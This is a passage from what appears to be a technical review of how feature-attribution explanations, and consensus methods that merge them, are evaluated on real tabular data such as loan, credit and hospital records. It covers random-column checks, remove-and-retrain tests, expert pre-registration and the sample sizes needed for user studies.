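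The problem is worse on Credit Default. About 78% of the customers did not default, so predicting repayment for everyone would be at least as accurate as the full network, which reached 77.4%. If a network does no better than a constant prediction, its accuracy can hardly show which features it needs. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) may have a similar problem with German Credit, where one feature was enough to reach 90% of the model's accuracy, whichever explainer chose it. Since 700 of the 1,000 applicants were good risks, approving everyone would also exceed that threshold if the full model's accuracy was below 78%.

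Correlation between features weakens the measure too. On the Adult dataset, removing the top 5–10% of features made the retrained network slightly more accurate for four of the five explainers. Katakam attributes this to related columns that could substitute for the removed ones. He also notes that the synthetic tests score each prediction's explanation separately, whereas the real-data test averages the explanations into one ranking. An explainer could therefore do well on the synthetic tests but only moderately well on the real-data test.

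The synthetic results may also overstate how well AGOP-IxG explains the network. On the two non-linear tasks, the network classified every training case correctly, even though Katakam had added random noise to the scores. It must have memorised some of that noise, possibly with the help of the irrelevant columns. AGOP-IxG filters out such weak patterns, which helps it recover the rule but could hide part of what the network does. The correct attributions also come from slopes, as AGOP-IxG's do. This may raise its score but can't fully explain it, because gradient × input uses slopes too and scored below SHAP.

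Running the removal test on the synthetic tables would help show whether the measure or the data is responsible. If the explainers also clustered there, the cause would be the measure, and if they remained far apart, it would more likely be the data. Until then, the experiment gives little reason to expect that an explainer chosen on synthetic data will be the best choice for a lender, but it also does not show that the synthetic ranking is wrong.

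### Merging SHAP and LIME for loan applications

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, merged attributions on a real-data task and then checked whether merging them made sense. They used a public table of 32,581 loan applications, about 22% of which ended in default. It contains some of the faults of operational data, including 165 duplicate rows, an applicant aged 144, and missing interest rates in almost a tenth of the rows. They filled the gaps and capped ages at 100. Their model, which combines four boosted-tree models with a neural network, reached an AUC of 0.954.

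Their consensus function applies min–max scaling to SHAP and LIME attributions and then averages them, which is similar to WISCA without the certainty weights. The two explainers shared eight of their top ten features, but the model has only 17 features, so two random lists of ten would share 5.9 on average.

The order of the features was less consistent. Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in the opposite order. The eight common features form 28 pairs, of which 20 were in the same order and eight were not, so tau is 12/28, or 0.43. With so few features, a value this high could easily occur by chance (p = 0.18). Tau also leaves out the largest disagreement, because LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, was eleventh under SHAP and therefore not among the eight.

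Pratama and Tseng conclude that averaging such rankings produces a third ranking that is "an artefact of the normalisation". For example, home ownership had the highest LIME score, which min–max scaling turns into 1, so its average is at least 0.5 even if its scaled SHAP score is 0. Income, which ranked third under SHAP with a scaled score of about 0.55, would fall behind home ownership unless its LIME score was also fairly high. Pratama and Tseng suggest keeping only the features that both explainers select, without ranking them.

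Calling the merged ranking an artefact may be too strong. With eight features, a statistically non-significant result does not prove that the explainers disagree about the order, and they agree on 20 of the 28 pairs. The researchers also explained 100 applications with SHAP but only 50 with LIME, which may account for some of the gap. Still, they had expected high agreement to make the merged explanation more robust, and their results don't support that for the order.

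Feature rankings differed more between explainers than between models. When the researchers applied SHAP to each of the five models, pairs of models shared an average of 8.6 of their top ten features, with a tau of 0.78. On this table, the choice between SHAP and LIME therefore seems to matter more than the choice among these models, although four of the five were boosted trees and might be expected to behave alike.

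Some of the table's columns also overlap. Each loan has a grade, which according to Pratama and Tseng already reflects the interest rate and the applicant's credit history. Of 17 features, SHAP ranked the grade second, the interest rate twelfth, and previous defaults sixteenth. This ranking may describe the model correctly, but an applicant who saw only the top features would not learn that an earlier default had counted against them through the grade.

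Even the direction of a feature's effect varied. Income moved the risk score in its more common direction in only 53% of the explained applications. This need not be an error, because some applicants earn more than others, but a single merged score for income would hide the difference. The researchers also had a language model turn merged attributions into a written explanation. In the one case they audited, the explanation left out the loan amount, which was the strongest reason for the high risk score, and said that three risk-lowering features raised the risk. One case cannot show how often this happens, and these mistakes arose after the attributions had been merged.

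Results on German Credit suggest that the 80% overlap does not carry over even to another credit table. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* reports that LIME shared only six of its top ten features with three versions of SHAP, which all had the same top ten. If the model used the table's usual twenty features, two randomly chosen top tens would share five on average.

*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, takes a more favourable view of agreement on German Credit. It reports similar patterns across explainers for loan length, loan amount and checking account status, and treats such agreement as the most informative. It also finds that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes give different signs to the same range of values. Signs are harder to compare in the tool's other example, which uses weather data with three classes. Evidence against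 one class could favour either of the other two, whereas with only two classes it always favours the other.

### Hospital records

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, came closest to operational data by using electronic records from two major Australian hospitals. One set of models predicted whether an adult patient's condition would trigger an alarm within eight hours, and the other predicted whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The researchers applied SHAP to a boosted-tree model and a neural network. They also explained the network with deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers.

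They measured how often all of these explanations had the same top features, counting only correct predictions and ignoring the order.

| Features compared | Alarm within eight hours | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 84% | 55% |
| Top two | 20% | Less than 1% |
| Top three | Less than 3% | Not reported |

These figures can't be compared with the 80% overlap for loan applications, because here a single difference between any two explanations counts as complete disagreement. They still suggest that a doctor could often rely on the first feature but would get a different list of three features from almost every method.

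The 84% agreement is hard to reconcile with another result. The top feature was administrative, such as the length of the patient's stay, in 37% of the boosted-tree explanations and in 2.7% of those from deep Taylor decomposition. If both results refer to roughly the same patients, the top features must have differed for at least a third of them, so agreement could not have exceeded about 66%. The researchers may have used different groups of patients for the two calculations.

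The hospital's monitoring system also recorded which measurement set off each alarm, such as blood pressure or oxygen saturation. Brankovic and colleagues used these records to check whether an explanation's top feature matched the measurement that later set off the alarm. The records are an unusually good source of outside evidence, but the comparison does not measure faithfulness, since a model might predict a blood pressure alarm from a patient's breathing rate.

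The alarm models' top features also included what appears to be the number of vital-sign records for each patient. Nurses may check a patient more often because they are already worried, so this number could reflect their judgement as well as the patient's condition. Random columns contain nothing like this, and a researcher designing a synthetic table might not think to add it.

Brankovic and colleagues, Dietz and colleagues, and Katakam compared explanations without merging them. Pratama and Tseng used only one consensus function and had no synthetic table for comparison. Neither these researchers nor Banegas-Luna and colleagues have scored the same consensus functions on both synthetic and operational data. It is therefore unknown whether WISCA's high hit rate, or even its lead over average rank, would hold on records like those from the two hospitals.

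## What can replace a known answer on real data

A bank can't calculate an explanation's hit rate on its own records, because nobody knows the rule that produced them. Many developers don't test their explanations at all. *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* cites a review in which 81% of the works that called a machine-learning application explainable did not measure the quality of its explanations.

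A tester can partly make up for the missing rule by adding random columns, calculating a new target for the real columns, removing features, asking experts or measuring people's decisions. Each check is narrower than a hit rate, and a consensus can pass any of them for the wrong reason.

### Adding random columns

The tester adds columns of random numbers to the data table, trains the model on it, and counts how often an explainer ranks a random column highly. Random numbers cannot help predict new cases, so they should rank below every useful feature.

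Schwarzschild and colleagues worried that PEAR, their method for training networks so that explainers agree, might produce agreement through uninformative explanations. To check, they doubled the number of columns in three public tables by adding random ones, then counted how often an explanation's top five features included at least one random column. On the Electricity table, this happened in 11.8% of LIME's explanations after ordinary training and 9.1% after PEAR training.

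Both figures are far below chance. The table had seven real and seven random columns, so a random top five avoids the random columns only if all five features come from the seven real ones:

chance of a random column in the top five = 1 − 21/2,002 = 0.99

There are 21 ways to choose five features from the seven real ones, and 2,002 ways to choose five from all 14, so guessing would put at least one random column in the top five about 99% of the time. LIME clearly did better than guessing, but that rate is easy to beat. A random column in the top five can also be harmless. If the model uses only four of the real features, it hardly matters which column comes fifth.

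On California Housing, the share for SHAP rose from 8.7% to 20.4% after agreement training, and it also rose for four of the other five explainers. It did not rise for any explainer on the other two tables. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that their training does not corrupt explanations, which seems fair for two of the three tables.

The differences between explainers matter more for a consensus. On the Bank Marketing table, after ordinary training, integrated gradients never ranked a random column in the top five, while SmoothGrad did so in 43.1% of cases. A tester could count how often a merged explanation does the same. If it does so more often than integrated gradients alone, merging has made the explanation worse in this respect.

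A high rank for a random column doesn't prove that the explainer is wrong, because the model may have memorised some of the noise. The tester can rule this out by taking a model that is already trained and adding code that removes the random columns before the data reaches it. The model then can't use those columns, so any credit they get from SHAP, LIME or permutation importance is an error. Impurity-based importance needs a different test because it comes from the training of the trees.

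Shuffled copies of real columns keep the original codes, gaps and number of distinct values, so they make the check harder than random numbers do. But a shuffled column is unrelated to all the others, so the check cannot detect errors caused by correlation. It also does little to test the order of the real features, so an explainer that swapped debt and years in job would still pass.

### Real columns with a calculated target

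Semi-synthetic data combines real feature columns with a target computed by a known rule. Chen and colleagues used it when they simulated a drug response from real gene measurements. A lender could keep its table of past applications, with the duplicate debt column, the blank fields and the odd codes, and replace the recorded outcomes with a new score:

new score = 0.5 × debt + 4 × missed payments + 6 if income is blank

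Applicants above some threshold count as defaulters. The lender knows which features the rule uses, so it can calculate a hit rate for each consensus function and compare it with that of the best single explainer.

The rule also has to cover applicants whose debt is blank. The lender could add a fixed number of points for them, which makes the blank informative, or treat their debt as average, which makes the blank neutral. The lender should also repeat the test with many different rules, because a single rule might happen to use only complete, unrelated columns and be about as easy as those in the WISCA experiment.

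When columns are correlated, an accurate model may rely on features outside the rule, like the postcode in the loan example, and a faithful explanation would then get a low hit rate. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) avoid this in the synthetic data for *OpenXAI*, a set of tools for testing explainers, by making all features independent within well-separated clusters of rows, each with its own relevant features and weights. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data follows the rule, but a lender using such data would have to give up the correlations it wanted to test.

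The lender could instead apply the explainers directly to the formula, much as researchers do with handcrafted models. The formula never uses the credit bureau's copy of debt, so interventional SHAP should give that column an attribution of 0. If the lender then explains a model trained on the same table, any further drop in the hit rate comes from what the model learned.

Replacing the real outcome with a calculated target also removes the outcome's connections to the other columns. Staff sent reminder letters to people who had stopped paying, so the letters column nearly determines the recorded defaults but not the calculated ones. This leak disappears unless the lender also calculates a new letters column. In the bike-rental table, casual and registered riders would no longer add up to the target. People may also have left income blank for reasons connected to their real defaults, but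 the calculated defaults keep only the connections written into the rule.

Islam and colleagues show how much can be lost when operational records are turned into test data. They wanted to test explanations of take-off delays without exposing the original data, which covered 7.6 million flights in Europe in 2019. They removed all rows with missing values, noise or outliers, and grouped the rest into six clusters. From each cluster they picked 300 flights and made 100 altered copies of each, which gave 180,000 rows. They then drew each flight's delay at random from the range of delays in its cluster.

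This table no longer has the gaps, and within a cluster no feature can explain why one flight left later than another. There is also no formula to compare an explanation with. Islam and colleagues compare SHAP and LIME with attributions from their own method, which multiplies each feature's value by a fixed weight and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction. Since this method is itself an explainer, a good match shows only that the methods agree.

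### Removing features and retraining

If a feature matters, a model should do worse without it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They designed it for images, but it also works on tables:

1. Train a model and calculate attributions for every row of the training and test data.
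2. In each row, replace the highest-ranked features, for example the top 10%, with their column averages.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data, and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Repeat this with larger shares of the features, and with a random ranking for comparison.

The faster accuracy falls, the better the ranking. Training varies from run to run, so Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each setting.

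Retraining matters because a model can fail on altered data simply for lack of training on similar data. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large set of photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs.

They also tested ROAR on a synthetic table with 16 features, of which four were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features at the top. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 had been removed, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good.

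However, ROAR has trouble with duplicate columns. In the earlier table with two identical debt columns, the model calculates debt + 0.8 × missed payments and doesn't use the copy. Suppose the outcome follows the same formula, each column has a variance of 1, and the lender retrains a linear regression after each removal. Under ROAR, a higher error means a better ranking.

| Ranking | Squared error without the top feature | Squared error without the top two |
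|---|---|---|
| Debt, missed payments, copy (correct) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Debt, copy, missed payments | 0 | 1 |
| Missed payments, debt, copy | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Removing the debt feature doesn't reduce performance because the new model uses its copy instead, so the most important feature looks unimportant. The correct ranking scores worst of the three. A consensus that wrongly moved missed payments to the top, as the plain mean of two kinds of SHAP did in the earlier example, would score better.

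Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem with redundant features and suggest looking for sudden drops in accuracy as more features are removed. They also recommend blanking out any feature that the original model is known to ignore before retraining. This would solve the lender's problem. Without the copy, removing debt raises the error to 1 and removing missed payments raises it to 0.64, so the correct ranking scores higher. But this works only if the model ignores the copy completely, and a neural network or random forest would probably use both columns. The lender would then have to remove the two together.

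Another option is to keep the top features, remove the rest and retrain. Sarpong and Commey call this KAR, for "keep and retrain". A lower error means a better ranking. Keeping only debt gives an error of 0.64, and keeping debt and missed payments gives 0, so no other ranking does better than the correct one. But a ranking with the copy in place of debt gets the same result, even though the model never uses the copy.

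This happens because both tests measure how much information the columns contain about the outcome, and the original model may not rely on the most informative columns. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a ranking can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. Suppose default depends only on debt. One model relies on debt, another relies on a useless application number, and an explainer reports both correctly. If someone replaces both explanations with a fixed list that puts debt first, the list contains no information about either model, but the average ROAR score improves because removing debt always destroys the information about default.

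In tests on three sets of images, Song and colleagues blurred the attributions without looking at the model or the image. One type of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. Blurring makes no sense for a loan table, but a plain mean or a vote also processes attributions without looking at the model. The combined attributions cannot contain information about the model that the original ones lacked. They may still be more accurate than the originals, for instance because errors cancel out, but a better ROAR score does not prove this.

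On a table, removing a feature's values can also reveal the outcome. Suppose an explainer ranks debt first only for applicants who owe a lot. Step 2 sets their debt to exactly the average, 10, and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The new model can learn that a debt of exactly 10 means high risk, so accuracy hardly falls and the ranking looks poor. Using one ranking for the whole table, as Katakam did, avoids this, but then the test no longer covers explanations of single predictions.

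ROAR also gives some evidence on averaging. Hooker and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averaged gradients over 15 altered copies of each image, did worse than a single gradient. Squaring the gradients before averaging did far better than both a single gradient and a random ranking. Squaring removes the signs, so positive and negative values can't cancel out. This suggests that how one averages can matter more than whether one averages at all, though the copies all went through the same explainer, so it doesn't test merging different ones.

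The main drawback is computing time. Comparing six explainers and five consensus functions at ten levels of removal, with five repetitions, takes 550 training runs, which is manageable for a few thousand loan applications.

### Changing the inputs of an existing model

A lender that wants to explain its current model may prefer to change the inputs rather than the model, but realistic replacement values are hard to find. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) tests SHAP and LIME on models that predict how companies ship their goods. The test replaces up to ten of the highest-ranked features with their averages, then compares the change in the predicted probability of air freight with the change when features are removed in random order.

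Of the 47 features, 43 are yes-or-no columns, so an average such as 0.3 never occurs in them in a real shipment. The study therefore repeats the test with values drawn at random from the training data, which keeps each of these columns at 0 or 1. This is a clear improvement, but the columns can still combine in impossible ways, as with the shuffled loan purposes.

OpenXAI includes two measures of this kind. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, is the change in the predicted probability when the tester alters the features that an explanation ranks highest, so a larger gap is better. PGU is the same measure for the unimportant features, so a smaller gap is better. The tools also measure stability, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and fairness, which compares the scores for groups such as men and women. On a table of incomes, the faithfulness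 of SHAP's explanations differed noticeably between groups.

The collection has seven public benchmark datasets, including German Credit, COMPAS and HELOC. For logistic regression, Agarwal and colleagues also compare each explanation with a "ground truth", which seems to be the model's coefficients. The table shows some of their results.

| Explainer | HELOC, rank correlation with ground truth | HELOC, PGI | Adult, rank correlation with ground truth | Adult, PGI |
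|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 | 1.000 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 | 0.876 | 0.126 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 | 0.319 | 0.062 |
| Random attributions | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.043 |

SHAP scores only a little better than random on PGI, but this doesn't show that its explanations were wrong. In the loan example, SHAP and the plain gradient had a rank correlation of only 0.4, although both were correct. Scoring explanations against the coefficients will always favour the plain gradient. PGI probably favours it too if the alterations are small and similar for every feature, because the size of their effect then depends on the coefficients and not on how far an applicant is from the average.

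Users can add their own explainers to OpenXAI, so a researcher could enter a consensus function and compare it with its components on all seven tables. The result would depend heavily on the settings. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues reviewed 65 studies and found 20 different criteria for judging explanations in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (2024). They note that results on tabular data often change when researchers adjust the test's parameters, so a good score may reflect the test rather than the explanation.

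### Choosing a measure for the intended use

With so many measures available, a developer could try several and report the one on which the consensus explanation scores best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that the purpose of the explanation should determine the measure. It compares eight measures of faithfulness and describes each by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results.

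The loan applicant with a risk score of 45 shows how two tests can disagree without either containing a mistake. SHAP ranks debt first and the plain gradient ranks missed payments first. If the tester sets the top feature to its average, the score falls by 10 for debt and by 4 for missed payments, so SHAP does better. If the tester lowers the top feature by one unit, the score falls by 0.5 for debt and by 4 for missed payments, so the plain gradient does better.

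An explanation can score well on one measure that Shanklin and colleagues discuss and poorly on another. Sufficiency checks whether the model makes the same prediction when only the selected features remain. Comprehensiveness checks whether the prediction changes when those features are removed. The earlier applicant has a high income and a valuable house, either of which is enough for approval. An explanation that names only income is perfectly sufficient but fails on comprehensiveness, because the applicant would still be approved for the house if income were removed.

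Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to a legal requirement that lenders in the United States tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of Shapley values that compares the applicant with someone the lender would approve.

The choice of comparison applicant can change the main reason for a rejection. Suppose the lender in the loan example rejects scores above 37, and a typical applicant who barely passes earns 35, owes 26, has been in the job for three years and has missed one payment. Compared with this person, the rejected applicant gets 4 points for missed payments and 2 for debt, so missed payments are the main reason. Compared with the average applicant, the main reason is debt, with 10 points. Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison with people close to the cut-off, because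 the notice should show applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this choice, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

The treatment of interactions is harder to settle. In another example from the same paper, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

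| Feature | Shapley value | Drop in risk if only this feature improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley calculation splits the 4 points between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries instead. But correcting either credit history or credit use would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use was an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

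However, the last column isn't always the better guide. If the 4 points applied when either problem was present, fixing one alone would change nothing, so both would get 0 in that column. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender has to justify its choice. A consensus that averaged the two columns would not make the choice easier, because credit history, credit use and late payments would each get 3, leaving three equal candidates for two places on the notice.

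### Recording experts' expectations in advance

People who see an explanation first can usually find a reason for it, so a researcher can come to accept that fewer casual riders mean more bike rentals. Velmurugan and colleagues list coherence (agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs) separately from correctness.

Experts who record their expectations in advance are less able to adjust their judgement to fit the explanations they later see. Before anyone runs an explainer, each expert gets a list of the columns, with their definitions and when staff fill them in. The expert writes down which five features should matter most, whether each should raise or lower the prediction, and which columns the model should not use. The tester then compares these lists with the consensus explanation and with the explanation from each individual explainer.

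This would have caught some of the problems in the WISCA tests. A doctor who learned when the Schiller result becomes available could have objected to it before seeing it at the top of an explanation. A bike operator would have expected another casual rider to raise the total, so the negative attribution would have counted as a mismatch.

The tester can also calculate how much agreement to expect by chance. If a table has 20 features, two random lists of five share 1.25 features on average. They share three or more about 7% of the time, and four or more about 0.5% of the time. If four of a consensus's top five features match an expert's list of five, the match is very unlikely to be luck. The tester can't make this comparison when experts only say whether an explanation makes sense.

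If the experts have already seen the explanations, the tester can mix in decoys, such as explanations for other applicants. Experts who approve the decoys as often as the real explanations are not giving useful evidence. This is a realistic concern, since participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues often preferred an explanation because it fitted their intuition.

Comparing an explanation with the experts' list still doesn't show whether it is faithful. Suppose the experts expect debt to come first, and the consensus ranks postcode first. The lender can change only the postcode in a sample of applications and run the model again. If the predictions change a lot, the model relies on postcode, and the lender has found a fault in the model. If they barely change, the consensus is probably wrong.

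The lender should do the same when the consensus matches the list, in case the explanation looks sensible but the model relies on something senseless.

Experts can also be wrong or disagree. An explainer that correctly reports a new and surprising pattern will score badly against their lists. Several experts should therefore write their lists independently. If the lists share hardly more features than they would by chance, they are too unreliable to test an explainer.

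### Testing whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can be faithful and still be of no use to the person who reads it. Velmurugan and colleagues describe a common distinction between tests without users, tests in which laypeople do simplified tasks, and tests with the actual users in their normal setting. For a lender, the last kind would mean giving loan officers past applications with known outcomes and assigning each officer at random to one of four groups:

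| Group | What the loan officer sees |
|---|---|
| Data only | The application |
| Model score | The application and the predicted risk |
| Best single explainer | The same, with the explanation from the explainer that did best in earlier tests |
| Consensus | The same, with the merged explanation instead |

All groups should see the same applications, so that none gets easier cases. The comparison between the last two groups is the most important for a consensus method. If both do equally well, the lender can skip merging explanations. The other comparisons show whether explanations, or even the model's score, help.

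Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) ran an early study of this type in *How can I choose an explainer?*. Fraud analysts judged real transactions with the help of a model already in use. They first saw only the data, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models. The analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, when they saw only the data. Adding explanations made them more accurate than the score alone did, but still less accurate than they were with only the data.

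Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) returned to the same task in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They changed parts of the set-up that did not reflect how the analysts would use the model, and this time found no evidence that the explanations added anything. Neither study tested a consensus, but together they show how sensitive such results are to details of the design, even with real data and professional users.

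Small studies can easily miss a useful effect. Suppose loan officers make the right decision in 70% of cases with the model's score and 75% with an explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The four groups would therefore need about 5,000 decisions in total. The difference between a consensus and the best single explainer is probably smaller, and detecting a rise from 75% to 77% would take about 7,150 decisions per group.

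The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, which they are not if each loan officer makes many of them, because a strict officer will be strict all day. If each officer makes 50 decisions, and the correlation between one officer's results is 0.05, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each group then needs about 4,300 decisions from 86 officers, which is more officers than many lenders employ. Having three officers make thousands of decisions each would not solve the problem, because the result would depend too much on those three people.

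Past loans also cover only the applicants the lender accepted. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the study cannot show whether explanations help with the kind of application the lender usually rejects.

Even a clear improvement would not prove that the explanations were faithful. If the model is right in 80% of cases and loan officers alone in 70%, an officer who always copies the model will reach 80%. Any explanation that makes people trust the model could have this effect, even one generated for a different applicant. A fifth group that sees mismatched explanations would show how much of the improvement comes from trust alone.

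The tester should also look separately at the cases where the model is wrong, because a good explanation should help people notice the model's mistakes. With 1,250 decisions per group and a model that is right 80% of the time, each group would have only 250 such cases. If officers catch about half of the mistakes, the study could reliably detect only differences between groups of about 12 percentage points or more.
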